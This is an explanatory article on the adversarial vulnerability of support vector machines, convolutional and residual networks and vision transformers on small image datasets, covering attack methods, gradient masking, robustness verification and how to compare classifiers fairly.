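# Adversarial vulnerability of support vector machines, convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers on small images

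## The classifiers, the image datasets and the attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier mislabel it. In images, the change can be too slight for a person to notice. Researchers have found such perturbations for support vector machines, convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers, though the size needed varies by model. Much of the work comparing these families uses images about 30 pixels on a side, because small datasets let researchers train and test many models quickly. Fair comparison is difficult because classifiers from different families usually also differ in size, training procedure and training data, and an attack that finds tiny perturbations for one classifier may miss them for another.

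### How pixels become a label

All these classifiers take an image as a list of numbers. A 28×28 greyscale image has 784 pixel values, so it can be treated as a point in a 784-dimensional space. Each classifier divides that space into labelled regions, and the surface where two labels meet is the decision boundary. The families of classifiers differ in how they build that boundary.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and picks one of two classes by the sign of the total. This total, or score, is $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and the boundary where it equals zero is a hyperplane. Many hyperplanes may separate the same training images. The SVM chooses the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training point (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014, *Security Evaluation of Support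 Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*). Real data rarely separate cleanly, so a parameter C sets how heavily training penalises images that violate the margin. For ten classes, one trains several two-class machines and combines their scores.

A kernel SVM compares the input with training images. Its score is $g(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i k(x, x_i) + b$, where the $x_i$ are training images, the $y_i$ their labels (+1 or −1), the $\alpha_i$ learned weights, and $k$ a kernel, a function that measures similarity. Only training images on or inside the margin get a nonzero weight. The common Gaussian (RBF) kernel, $k(x, x_i) = \exp(-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2)$, equals 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as the distance between the images grows. The parameter $\gamma$ sets the kernel width, the distance over which two images count as similar. A large $\gamma$ gives a narrow kernel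 and a boundary that can bend tightly around single training images. A kernel SVM is still a linear SVM in a feature space that the kernel defines implicitly, but its boundary is curved in pixel space.

A convolutional network passes the image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small grids of weights called filters, often 3×3, across its input, computes a weighted sum at every position and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero. The next layer takes the resulting grids as its input. A final linear layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Because a filter uses the same weights at every position, shifting an object in the image shifts the filter's response with it, a property called translation equivariance.

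A residual network (ResNet) is a convolutional network with shortcuts that add the input of each block of a few layers to the block's output. If the block computes $F(x)$ from its input $x$, the result is $x + F(x)$. A block whose filters output values near zero therefore passes its input on almost unchanged, and the training signal reaches the early layers through the additions. This makes very deep networks practical to train. Names such as ResNet18 include the number of layers.

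A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches. *Powerful Design of Small Vision Transformer on CIFAR10* (Wu, 2025), for example, splits a 32×32 colour image into 64 patches of 4×4 pixels, each containing 48 numbers. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. Self-attention layers then mix the patches by computing how strongly each patch should draw on every other and taking the corresponding weighted averages. Between attention layers, a small fully connected network processes each vector separately. Each of these two steps adds its input to its output, as a residual network does. An extra vector, the class token, passes through the layers with the patches, and the model computes the class scores from its final state.

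### Four small datasets

| Dataset | Content | Format | Input dimensions | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 28×28, grey | 784 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | fashion products | 28×28, grey | 784 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| SVHN | digits from house numbers in street photographs | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 73,257 | 26,032 |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs of animals and vehicles | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 50,000 | 10,000 |

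Each colour pixel takes three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a 32 × 32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions. Xiao (2017) designed Fashion-MNIST as a drop-in replacement for MNIST, with the same format and split. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue also lists an optional pool of 531,131 extra images for SVHN. All four datasets have ten classes, but they differ in difficulty. In *CoSwin* (2025), standard networks trained from scratch correctly label over 99% of MNIST images, just under 98% of SVHN images, and between 90% and 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

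Fifty or seventy thousand images is a small training set for a vision transformer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), who introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, attribute this to its having fewer built-in assumptions about images. Convolutional layers have locality, the two-dimensional neighbourhood of pixels and translation equivariance built in, whereas a transformer's attention spans the whole image from the first layer and the model has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. After training on the 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet without strong regularisation, their transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of comparable size. Pre-training on 14 to 300 million images closed the gap or reversed it. Researchers therefore usually pre-train a transformer on a large collection and then fine-tune it (continue its training) on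 the small dataset.

Training a transformer from scratch does work, with effort. Wu cites a tiny transformer that reached only 80% on CIFAR-10, and got 93.65% from one of his own with heavy data augmentation (random crops, blends and distortions of the training images), about level with the convolutional reference figure of 93.58%. *CoSwin* reports 93.44% for a transformer, 90.27% for a ResNet18 and 94.63% for a ResNet56, which suggests that depth and training recipe matter at least as much as the model family. *Escaping the Big Data Paradigm with Compact Transformers* (2021) reports up to 98% with a modified design. *Dynamic self-ensemble on multi-exit residual vision transformer for small-data image classification* (2026) still treats the need for large amounts of data as a problem to solve. Pre-training complicates robustness comparisons, because if the transformer had millions of extra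 images and the ResNet did not, a difference between them may come from the data.

### What the attacker may change, and how to score it

A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number computed from the list of pixel changes. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. The budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured in a stated norm.

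Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A common $\ell_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 0.031, which lets the attacker change a value of 128, a middling grey, to anything from 120 to 136. The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, and if each moves by the full 8/255, the perturbation has an $\ell_2$ norm of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. A budget is hard to interpret without its norm, because an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.74 would also let the attacker move a single value all the way from 0 to 1, a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm of only 1.

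Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within a given budget. A better attack can only lower that figure, so a published robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one.

An image's boundary distance is the norm of the smallest perturbation that changes the label the classifier gives it. For a two-class classifier with score $f$, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, define it as the minimum of $\lVert r \rVert_2$ subject to $f(x) f(x+r) \le 0$, so the score must reach zero or change sign. With a perfect attack, robust accuracy at budget $\epsilon$ would be the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose boundary distance exceeds $\epsilon$.

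Fawzi and colleagues warn against equating boundary distance with the SVM's margin. The margin is the smallest distance over the training points, whereas they measure robustness by the average distance. A kernel SVM's margin also lies in the kernel's feature space, while the attacker changes pixels, so a wide margin does not guarantee a large boundary distance in pixel space. A large boundary distance does not mean that the classifier is accurate either, since a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust.

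Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients. The gradient gives the rate at which the score changes with each pixel. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, or examples made on another model. An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model other than the one it was made on. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey and history of the field, reserves the term "gray-box" for attacks in which the attacker trains a substitute model on similar data. Other researchers often call these attacks black-box.

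Biggio and Roli also object to the common idea that an adversarial perturbation should be as small as possible, because an attacker with a perturbation budget would rather use all of it and get a confident error. Comparisons between classifiers use both kinds of attack. The search for the smallest perturbation estimates the distance to the decision boundary, and the attack at a fixed budget estimates robust accuracy.

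### Training against the attack

The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the model on perturbed images that an attack recomputes against the current model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

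Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $(x,y)$ is an image and its correct label drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the model's prediction gets worse. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, which in their experiments are all those within an $\ell_\infty$ budget. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the allowed perturbation that most raises the loss of a fixed model. The trainer then adjusts the parameters in the outer minimum to make the average loss over the data as low as possible under those worst perturbations. If $S$ contains only the zero perturbation, the formula describes ordinary training.

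Nobody can be sure of finding the exact inner maximum for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes repeated gradient steps and, after each one, brings the perturbation back within the allowed budget if it has gone outside.

### The first attacks

Researchers knew that classifiers were vulnerable to adversarial attacks before they found this weakness in deep networks. Biggio and Roli trace the first attacks on learned classifiers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that spammers could get past linear text filters by changing a few well-chosen words. Some researchers came to expect nonlinear classifiers to resist attacks better. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov seemed to confirm this when their most aggressive attack on a Gaussian-kernel SVM that detected malicious PDF files succeeded on only 0.025%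 of them. Biggio and Roli think the success rate was low because the attack, though good enough for linear classifiers, was too simple for a curved boundary.

In work first published that same year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, followed the gradient of the classifier's own score instead, a method that applies to any classifier with a differentiable score. Their image experiment was a toy. They trained a linear SVM on 100 MNIST digits to tell 3 from 7, then altered a 3 by ten grey levels per step, up to 5,000 grey levels in total over the 784 pixels. The SVM came to label it a 7, although it bore only a weak resemblance to one. (*Wild Patterns* later describes this as an attack on nonlinear classifiers, but the original paper specifies a linear kernel.)

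The paper's other experiment, on PDF malware, added kernel SVMs and neural networks. Adding five to ten keywords to a file got it past the linear SVM almost every time. The Gaussian-kernel SVM did somewhat better, and the neural networks appeared much more robust. Biggio and colleagues doubted that last result because the networks' scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, which left the attack with no gradient to follow. Once they added a term to the attack that pulled the altered files towards legitimate ones, the networks failed much more often.

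Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reached the same weakness from another side. By Biggio and Roli's account they wanted to see what deep networks had learned, looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's label, and expected visible changes to the object or its background. The changes turned out to be almost imperceptible. On MNIST they measured the average distortion needed to bring accuracy on the training images down to zero, as the root-mean-square change per pixel on the scale from 0 to 1:

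| Classifier | Clean test error | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Linear classifier on autoencoder features | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The most accurate linear classifier and the two networks failed at about the same distortion, roughly 16 grey levels per pixel, or an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.7. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, more than doubled the distortion needed to fool the linear classifier, but the classifier then mislabelled one in five clean test images. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, many times larger than any of these perturbations, made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them were still labelled correctly.

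Models other than deep networks are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed this out a year after Szegedy and colleagues reported their result, because many readers had taken it as a flaw specific to deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues had used only fully connected networks on MNIST, and their results for convolutional networks were early ones on the much larger photographs of ImageNet. They also wrote that deep networks break the smoothness assumption behind many kernel methods, but they did not attack a kernel machine to see whether it was less vulnerable.

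## Measuring vulnerability fairly across different kinds of classifier

For a linear SVM, a short calculation gives the distance from an image to the decision boundary. For the other classifiers, researchers usually have to search for a perturbation that changes the predicted class. If the search fails, the boundary may be far away or the search may have been poor.

Most attacks start from the gradient of a score or loss with respect to the pixels. For a linear SVM, the gradient of the score is the weight vector $w$ at every image. For a kernel SVM, it is an explicit sum over training images. For convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers, software computes the gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the loss back through the layers. Residual shortcuts and attention layers only add steps to this calculation, so the same attack code runs on all three.

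Many libraries build a ten-class SVM by training one SVM for each of the 45 pairs of classes and letting them vote. The vote count changes only in whole steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and a gradient-based attack has to use the 45 underlying scores instead.

### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

The fast gradient sign method, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced, uses a single gradient:

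$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attacker keeps only the signs of the gradient, moves every pixel by the full budget $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. No $\ell_\infty$ attack can do better against a two-class linear SVM, because the gradient is the same everywhere. When the boundary is curved, the gradient can change as the pixels move, so the gradient at the original image may not give the best direction for the full step.

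PGD recomputes the gradient along the way. With step size $\eta$, each iteration is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \eta \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

where $\Pi$ returns the image to the allowed set. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, $\Pi$ clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the whole perturbation if it has grown too long. Many attackers also start from several random points inside the budget and keep the best result. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, ran 100 steps of $\epsilon/10$ each, enough for a pixel to cross the allowed range several times if the gradient changes sign.

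DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, has no fixed budget and looks for the nearest boundary. If a two-class score $f$ were linear, the shortest $\ell_2$ move to the boundary would be

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_2^2} \, \nabla f(x)$$

DeepFool takes this step as if the score were linear, recomputes the score and gradient at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. With ten classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each of the other nine and steps towards the closest. The length of the final perturbation is an upper bound on the boundary distance, since a shorter perturbation may exist in a direction DeepFool did not search.

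AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, combines four attacks so that researchers do not have to tune one for each model:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for networks. It halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD tries the rival classes in turn. Its loss is the gap between the correct class's score and the rival's, divided by a gap among the top scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, whereas it can drive the gradient of cross-entropy to zero.
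- FAB looks for the nearest boundary, much as DeepFool does, but keeps pulling the search back towards the original image.
- Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps a change if it brings the image closer to an error. It needs the scores but no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This is stricter than reporting the lowest of four accuracies. If one attack breaks ten images out of 100 and another breaks a different ten, accuracy is 90% under either attack alone but 80% when both are counted.

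"AutoAttack" in a paper does not always mean all four. Yadav and colleagues ran only APGD-CE, alongside ordinary PGD, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. Both attacks used cross-entropy, so a model on which that loss misbehaves could look too good under either. (The targeted loss needs at least four classes, so it would not have run on their two-class tasks anyway.)

### The gradient of a kernel SVM

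Write the Gaussian kernel with a width $\sigma$, where $\gamma = 1/(2\sigma^2)$. Differentiating the SVM's score $g(x)$ then gives

$$\nabla g(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \, k(x, x_i) \, \frac{x_i - x}{\sigma^2}$$

Each support vector (a training image with nonzero weight) pulls the image towards itself or pushes it away, depending on the support vector's label. The strength of the pull or push is the product of the support vector's weight, its kernel value and its distance from the image, divided by the squared kernel width.

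Suppose a support vector is at an $\ell_2$ distance of 6, the distance between two images that differ only in 36 pixels, which are black in one and white in the other. With $\sigma = 3$, the kernel value is $e^{-2}$, and the term has size $0.135 \times 6/9 \approx 0.09$ per unit of weight. With $\sigma = 1$, the kernel value is $e^{-18}$, and the term shrinks to about $0.00000009$. Dividing by a smaller $\sigma^2$ makes the term nine times larger, but the exponential makes it almost nine million times smaller. If every support vector is several widths away, the whole sum is close to zero and the score stays near its constant term $b$.

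An attack that rescales the gradient or uses only its sign can still work when the gradient is tiny. But narrowing the kernel also changes the gradient's direction. Suppose the nearest support vector of the image's own class is at distance 5 and the nearest of the other class is at distance 6. With $\sigma = 3$, their kernel values differ by a factor of 1.8, so both affect the direction. With $\sigma = 1$, they differ by a factor of about 245, so the attack moves the image away from its own class almost regardless of where the other class is.

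### Narrow kernels: robust, or only hard to attack?

In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) tested this on handwritten digits. They trained Gaussian-kernel SVMs on pairs of digits from MNIST and from USPS, a set of 16×16 scans of digits from envelopes. They then altered the images by gradient descent to lower the SVM's score. An attack counted as successful if the label changed within 30 steps. More steps would have changed more labels, but by then the alterations were easy to see. The table gives results for one pair from each dataset.

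| Digits | $\gamma$ | Clean accuracy | Success, lower digit to higher | Success, higher digit to lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 and 4 | 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| | 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| | 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| | 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| USPS, 2 and 3 | 0.01 | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| | 0.03 | 97.8% | 69.2% | 80.7% |
| | 0.06 | 97.8% | 36.3% | 42.9% |
| | 0.1 | 97.8% | 26.9% | 25.2% |

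Narrowing the kernel (raising $\gamma$) defeated most of the attacks without reducing clean accuracy, so at face value it seems an easy defence. The attacks fooled linear SVMs on the MNIST pairs every time.

But the attack itself may have been the problem. Han and Rubinstein scaled each step to move the most-changed pixel by at least five grey levels, so small gradients alone should not have limited it. They attribute the failures mostly to the direction of the steps, because an image can become less like its original class without becoming more like the other one, and end up in the gap between them. They could predict the attack's success rate fairly well without running it, from the share of support vectors that had a support vector of the opposite class within a distance of $2/\sqrt{\gamma}$. For 3s turned into 4s, that share fell from 100% at $\gamma = 0.01$ to 0.1% at $\gamma = 0.5$.

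They then built an attack for the ten-class problem that takes the rival class into account. If $f_i$ is the score of the current class and $f_j$ the next highest, it lowers the ratio $f_i/f_j$, whose gradient is

$$\nabla \frac{f_i}{f_j} = \frac{f_j \nabla f_i - f_i \nabla f_j}{f_j^2}$$

When both scores are positive and $f_i$ is larger, the step gives more weight to raising the rival class's score, which plain descent neglects, than to lowering the current class's score.

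On MNIST with $\gamma = 0.5$, plain descent succeeded on about 24% of images. The ratio attack succeeded on 100% for all five SVMs trained on separate subsets of the data, and it still did so when $\gamma$ varied from 0.01 to 10. Its average perturbation was no larger than that of plain descent's successful attacks. So the SVMs appeared robust on this task because gradient masking kept plain descent from reaching a nearby decision boundary.

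The ratio attack also changes the comparison with linear SVMs. Under plain descent, the linear SVMs failed on every image and the narrow-kernel SVMs on a quarter. Under the ratio attack, both failed on every image, and the changes that fooled the narrow-kernel SVMs were slightly smaller, with an average $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute pixel changes) of 17.4 to 18.1, against 19.3 to 20.9 for the linear SVMs. Neither attack minimizes the perturbation, so I would not rank the two kernels on that difference.

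The USPS result is less clear. The ratio attack raised the success rate from 38.2% to 71.2%, but Han and Rubinstein found that the rival's score, $f_j$, was always negative. Lowering the ratio then raises both scores, so the attack no longer favours the rival. The 29% of images that survived may be robust, or this attack may have been faulty too. The two-class results in the table are also unresolved, because a two-class SVM's scores are $f$ and $-f$, and the attack cannot lower their ratio, which is always −1. Han and Rubinstein claim robustness only to gradient descent, and say they are not suggesting that a larger $\gamma$ makes a model robust.

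### When an attack without gradients does better

A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradients and run a black-box attack, so a black-box attack that does better than the white-box ones is a sign that the gradients are misleading. Yadav and colleagues found this in a random-feature classifier with a Laplacian kernel, one of the models they compared with neural networks.

The Laplacian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x - x_i \rVert / \sigma)$, decays exponentially with distance rather than squared distance. A random-feature classifier approximates a kernel machine by replacing the sum over training images with a weighted sum of several thousand random waves across pixel space. The wave frequencies come from a Gaussian distribution for a Gaussian kernel and from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often, for a Laplacian kernel. Differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude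 by its frequency, so a few very high-frequency waves can dominate the gradient even though they barely affect the score over longer distances. The gradient is then large but points in the wrong direction, whereas with a narrow Gaussian kernel it nearly vanishes.

The black-box attack was SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). It draws a random vector $\Delta$ that has +1 or −1 for each pixel, measures the loss a small distance $\alpha$ either way along it, and estimates the gradient as

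$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{L(x + \alpha\Delta, y) - L(x - \alpha\Delta, y)}{2\alpha} \, \Delta$$

If the loss is roughly linear over that distance, each entry of $\hat{g}$ equals the true entry plus noise from all the other pixels, and the noise averages out over many random vectors. If all 784 entries of an MNIST gradient have the same size, the noise in one estimate is 28 times the signal, and the attacker must average about 784 estimates to reduce the noise to the size of the signal.

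SPSA compares points a finite distance apart, so ripples in the loss much shorter than that distance largely cancel out. It cut the robust accuracy of the Laplacian random-feature classifiers well below what the white-box attacks had found, even for one version that had seemed to hold up at very large perturbation budgets. SPSA was weaker than PGD against the Gaussian random-feature classifiers, as expected when gradients are reliable. Yadav and colleagues found no sign of gradient masking in their other models, including the exact kernel machines.

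SPSA still needs the loss to change between the two points it measures. On a plateau, the two losses are the same and the gradient estimate is zero, so SPSA and PGD both fail. Agreement between them is therefore better evidence against ripples than against flat regions, which are the more obvious worry for a narrow kernel. An attack that uses only labels can get around a plateau by starting from an image of another class and repeatedly halving the line between the two images until it finds where the label changes. That point may be far from the nearest boundary point, but it gives a starting point found without gradients.

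Running an attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 also tests whether it works. This budget lets the attacker turn every image into the same grey square. No classifier can then score above the share of the most common class, about 10% on these datasets, so an attack that leaves a higher accuracy has failed.

### Proofs instead of attacks

Verification replaces the search with bounds on the score over every image within the budget. For a two-class linear SVM, the bounds are exact. Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, find the lowest score by setting each pixel with a positive weight to the lowest value allowed and each pixel with a negative weight to the highest. They find the highest score by doing the reverse. If the two scores have different signs, the two images are a counterexample to robustness.

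For nonlinear kernels, the tool SAVer computes a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible score but may be too wide. Plain interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent, so if $x$ lies between −1 and 1, it puts $x - x$ between −2 and 2, although the answer is always 0. To reduce this error, SAVer also uses a second representation that records how each quantity depends on each pixel, and takes the overlap of the two ranges. In a toy example with four support vectors and a quadratic kernel, interval arithmetic put the score between −9.2 and 12.7, a range that includes both signs and so cannot show whether the label could change. The second representation put the score between 0.2 and 3.1, which proves that the label cannot change.

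Ranzato and Zanella compared SVMs on the first 100 MNIST test images with published results for two fully connected networks that other researchers had verified with a tool called DeepPoly. They left out images the SVMs misclassified. The table gives the share of images proved robust within an $\ell_\infty$ budget.

| Budget | Gaussian SVM | Degree-9 polynomial SVM | Network, adversarial training | Network, ordinary training |
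|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 100% | 98.9% | 98% | 95% |
| 0.020 | 100% | 97.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 0.030 | 100% | 96.7% | 80% | 10% |

Gradient masking cannot explain the Gaussian SVM's result, because a proof covers every possible attack. But the budgets are small for MNIST, where Mądry and colleagues used 0.3. The networks' figures, which Ranzato and Zanella read off charts, are also harder to interpret. An image without a proof may still be robust, so the ordinary network's 10% is a lower bound on its robustness, and part of the 90-point gap may come from DeepPoly's looser bounds.

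A later verifier shows that results can depend heavily on the tool used. In *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, Liu, Gu and Qin (2023) rewrite the SVM as a small network with one or two hidden layers. They then look for the lowest score in favour of the current label that any allowed perturbation can produce. Finding this minimum exactly is generally too hard, so they solve the Lagrangian dual, a related problem whose value can never exceed the true minimum. If the dual value is positive at any point in the computation, no allowed perturbation can change the label, and the program can stop.

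The experiments used two-class SVMs with the same parameters as Ranzato and Zanella's, on 100 test images per dataset and four pairs of classes: 0 and 1, 4 and 9, ankle boots and bags, and shirts and coats. For linear kernels, the two tools proved the same share of images robust. The new tool proved the same share or slightly more for polynomial kernels, and more on all four pairs for Gaussian kernels. The SVMs were the same, so the higher shares came from better proofs. These took more computing time, with up to 10.35 million iterations allowed.

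The share of images proven robust is at most a classifier's true robust accuracy, and the share that survives an attack is at least the true robust accuracy, provided both shares count the same images. It hardly matters which method is used when the two shares are close, but when they are far apart, neither is enough to tell which of two classifiers is more robust.

### How the winner can change

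Even a perfect attack would leave choices that affect the ranking. Consider two invented models, tested on the same 100 images with exact $\ell_\infty$ boundary distances:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without any attack | 5 | 15 |
| Correct, boundary closer than 2/255 | 15 | 15 |
| Correct, boundary between 2/255 and 8/255 | 60 | 30 |
| Correct, boundary beyond 8/255 | 20 | 40 |
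| Robust accuracy at 2/255 | 80% | 70% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 20% | 40% |

Under attack, model A's accuracy is ten points higher than the other model's at 2/255 but twenty points lower at 8/255, so a paper that reported only one budget could truthfully call either model more robust. A's lead at 2/255 doesn't reflect greater resistance to attack. The attack makes each model misclassify 15 images it had classified correctly, and A is ahead only because it started with ten more correct.

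One remedy for unequal clean accuracy is to report the share of initially correct images that are still classified correctly after the attack, which at 2/255 is 84% for A and 82% for B. But each model then has its own set of images, and the less accurate model's set may leave out the hard ones. Yadav and colleagues avoid this in one of their tests by comparing boundary distances image by image, on 388 Fashion-MNIST images that every model labelled correctly. That test covers only images that are easy enough for all the models.

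The norm can also change the result. In Yadav and colleagues' limited tests on CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network did about as well as kernel machines against $\ell_2$ attacks and better against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

Errors from pixel scaling are harder to notice. Han and Rubinstein scaled MNIST from 0 to 1 but USPS from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance, so $\gamma = 0.01$ on USPS corresponds to 0.04 on the MNIST scale. In a second round of tests, they capped the total change at 39.2 for MNIST and at 76.8 for two of the USPS pairs. On a common scale from 0 to 1, these caps allow an average change per pixel of 0.05 for MNIST and 0.15 for USPS. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the cap reduced the success rate for turning an MNIST 3 into a 4 from 100% to 34.5%. A similar error can occur with networks that divide pixels by their standard deviation, which is about 0.25 on CIFAR-10. If the attacker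 applies a budget of 8/255 after that division, the budget on the original 0 to 1 scale is only about 2/255.

Chance also affects some families more than others. Training an SVM is a convex problem, as Biggio and colleagues explain, so the same images and settings produce the same classifier. A network starts from random weights, so each training run can produce a different one. Yadav and colleagues report results for their fully connected networks from a single random seed, after checking that other seeds made little difference, and average their two-class random-feature results over ten seeds. The choice of test images also adds error. With 100 images, a measured robust accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about eight points, and with 10,000 images the margin is under one point.

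### Minimum conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison between families needs at least the following:

- All models use the same training and test images, and the researchers tune each family by the same rule, such as clean accuracy on held-out images. If one model gets adversarial training, extra data or heavier augmentation, so do the others, or the paper attributes the difference to the whole package and not to the architecture.
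- The paper states the norm and gives budgets on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, with any further scaling inside the model.
- Results cover a range of budgets, from zero up to one at which every model fails, and include clean accuracy.
- Each model faces PGD with many steps and several starting points, a loss based on score gaps, an attack without gradients, and an attack designed for its own weaknesses, such as the ratio attack for narrow kernels. An image counts as robust only if it survives them all.
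- Where a verifier exists, as it does for SVMs, the paper gives the proved share next to the share that survived the attacks.
- Models with random training appear as several independently trained copies, and the margin of error reflects both the copies and the number of test images.

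## Linear classifiers: why many tiny changes add up

For a linear classifier, an exact formula gives the nearest boundary without a search. The score is $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, so a perturbation $\delta$ changes it by $w \cdot \delta$ for any image. The perturbed image reaches the boundary when this change cancels the original score, so that $w \cdot \delta = -g(x)$.

With an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\epsilon$, the attacker does best by moving every pixel by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Pixel $i$ then contributes $\epsilon |w_i|$, and the contributions add up to $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the best perturbation points along $w$ itself and changes the score by $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_2$. The boundary distances are therefore

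$$d_\infty(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert_1}, \qquad d_2(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert_2}$$

The denominator is the dual norm of $w$, which is the largest change in score that a perturbation of norm 1 can cause. A high score alone does not show robustness, because multiplying $w$ and $b$ by ten makes every score ten times larger without changing any distance to the decision boundary.

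If an image of 784 pixels has a score of 3 and every weight is 0.05 or −0.05, then $\lVert w \rVert_1 = 784 \times 0.05 = 39.2$, and the $\ell_\infty$ distance is 3/39.2, about 0.077 or 19.5/255. Each pixel contributes less than 0.004 to the change in score, but together the 784 pixels change it by 3. The $\ell_2$ norm of $w$ is 1.4, so the $\ell_2$ distance is 2.14. The same perturbation is best under both norms because all the weights have the same size.

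Suppose instead that 196 pixels have weights of size 0.1 and the others have weight zero. The $\ell_2$ norm of $w$ is still 1.4 and the $\ell_2$ distance is still 2.14, but $\lVert w \rVert_1$ falls to 19.6 and the $\ell_\infty$ distance doubles. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker benefits from every pixel the classifier uses, so using fewer pixels helps the defender. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) applies a related idea. Its defence processes the image before classification, using the fact that a few large coefficients can describe a natural image well. The paper supports this defence with a theoretical analysis and experiments on MNIST.

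The formulas leave out the limits on pixel values. An attacker cannot darken a black pixel, and most MNIST pixels are black. If 600 of the 784 pixels in the first example are black, and the attack would need to darken half of those, the attacker can use only 484 pixels. Each must change by 0.124 instead of 0.077.

### Why random noise does so little

If every pixel in the first example instead moves by 0.077 in a random direction, up or down, each one still changes the score by about 0.0038, but roughly half the changes are positive and half negative, so most cancel. The typical change in score (one standard deviation) is $0.0038 \times \sqrt{784}$, or about 0.107. The attacker, moving each pixel by the same amount, changes the score by 3, which is 28 times as much. Even random changes of 0.5 per pixel would typically move the score by only 0.7, and would flip the label about once in 100,000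 tries.

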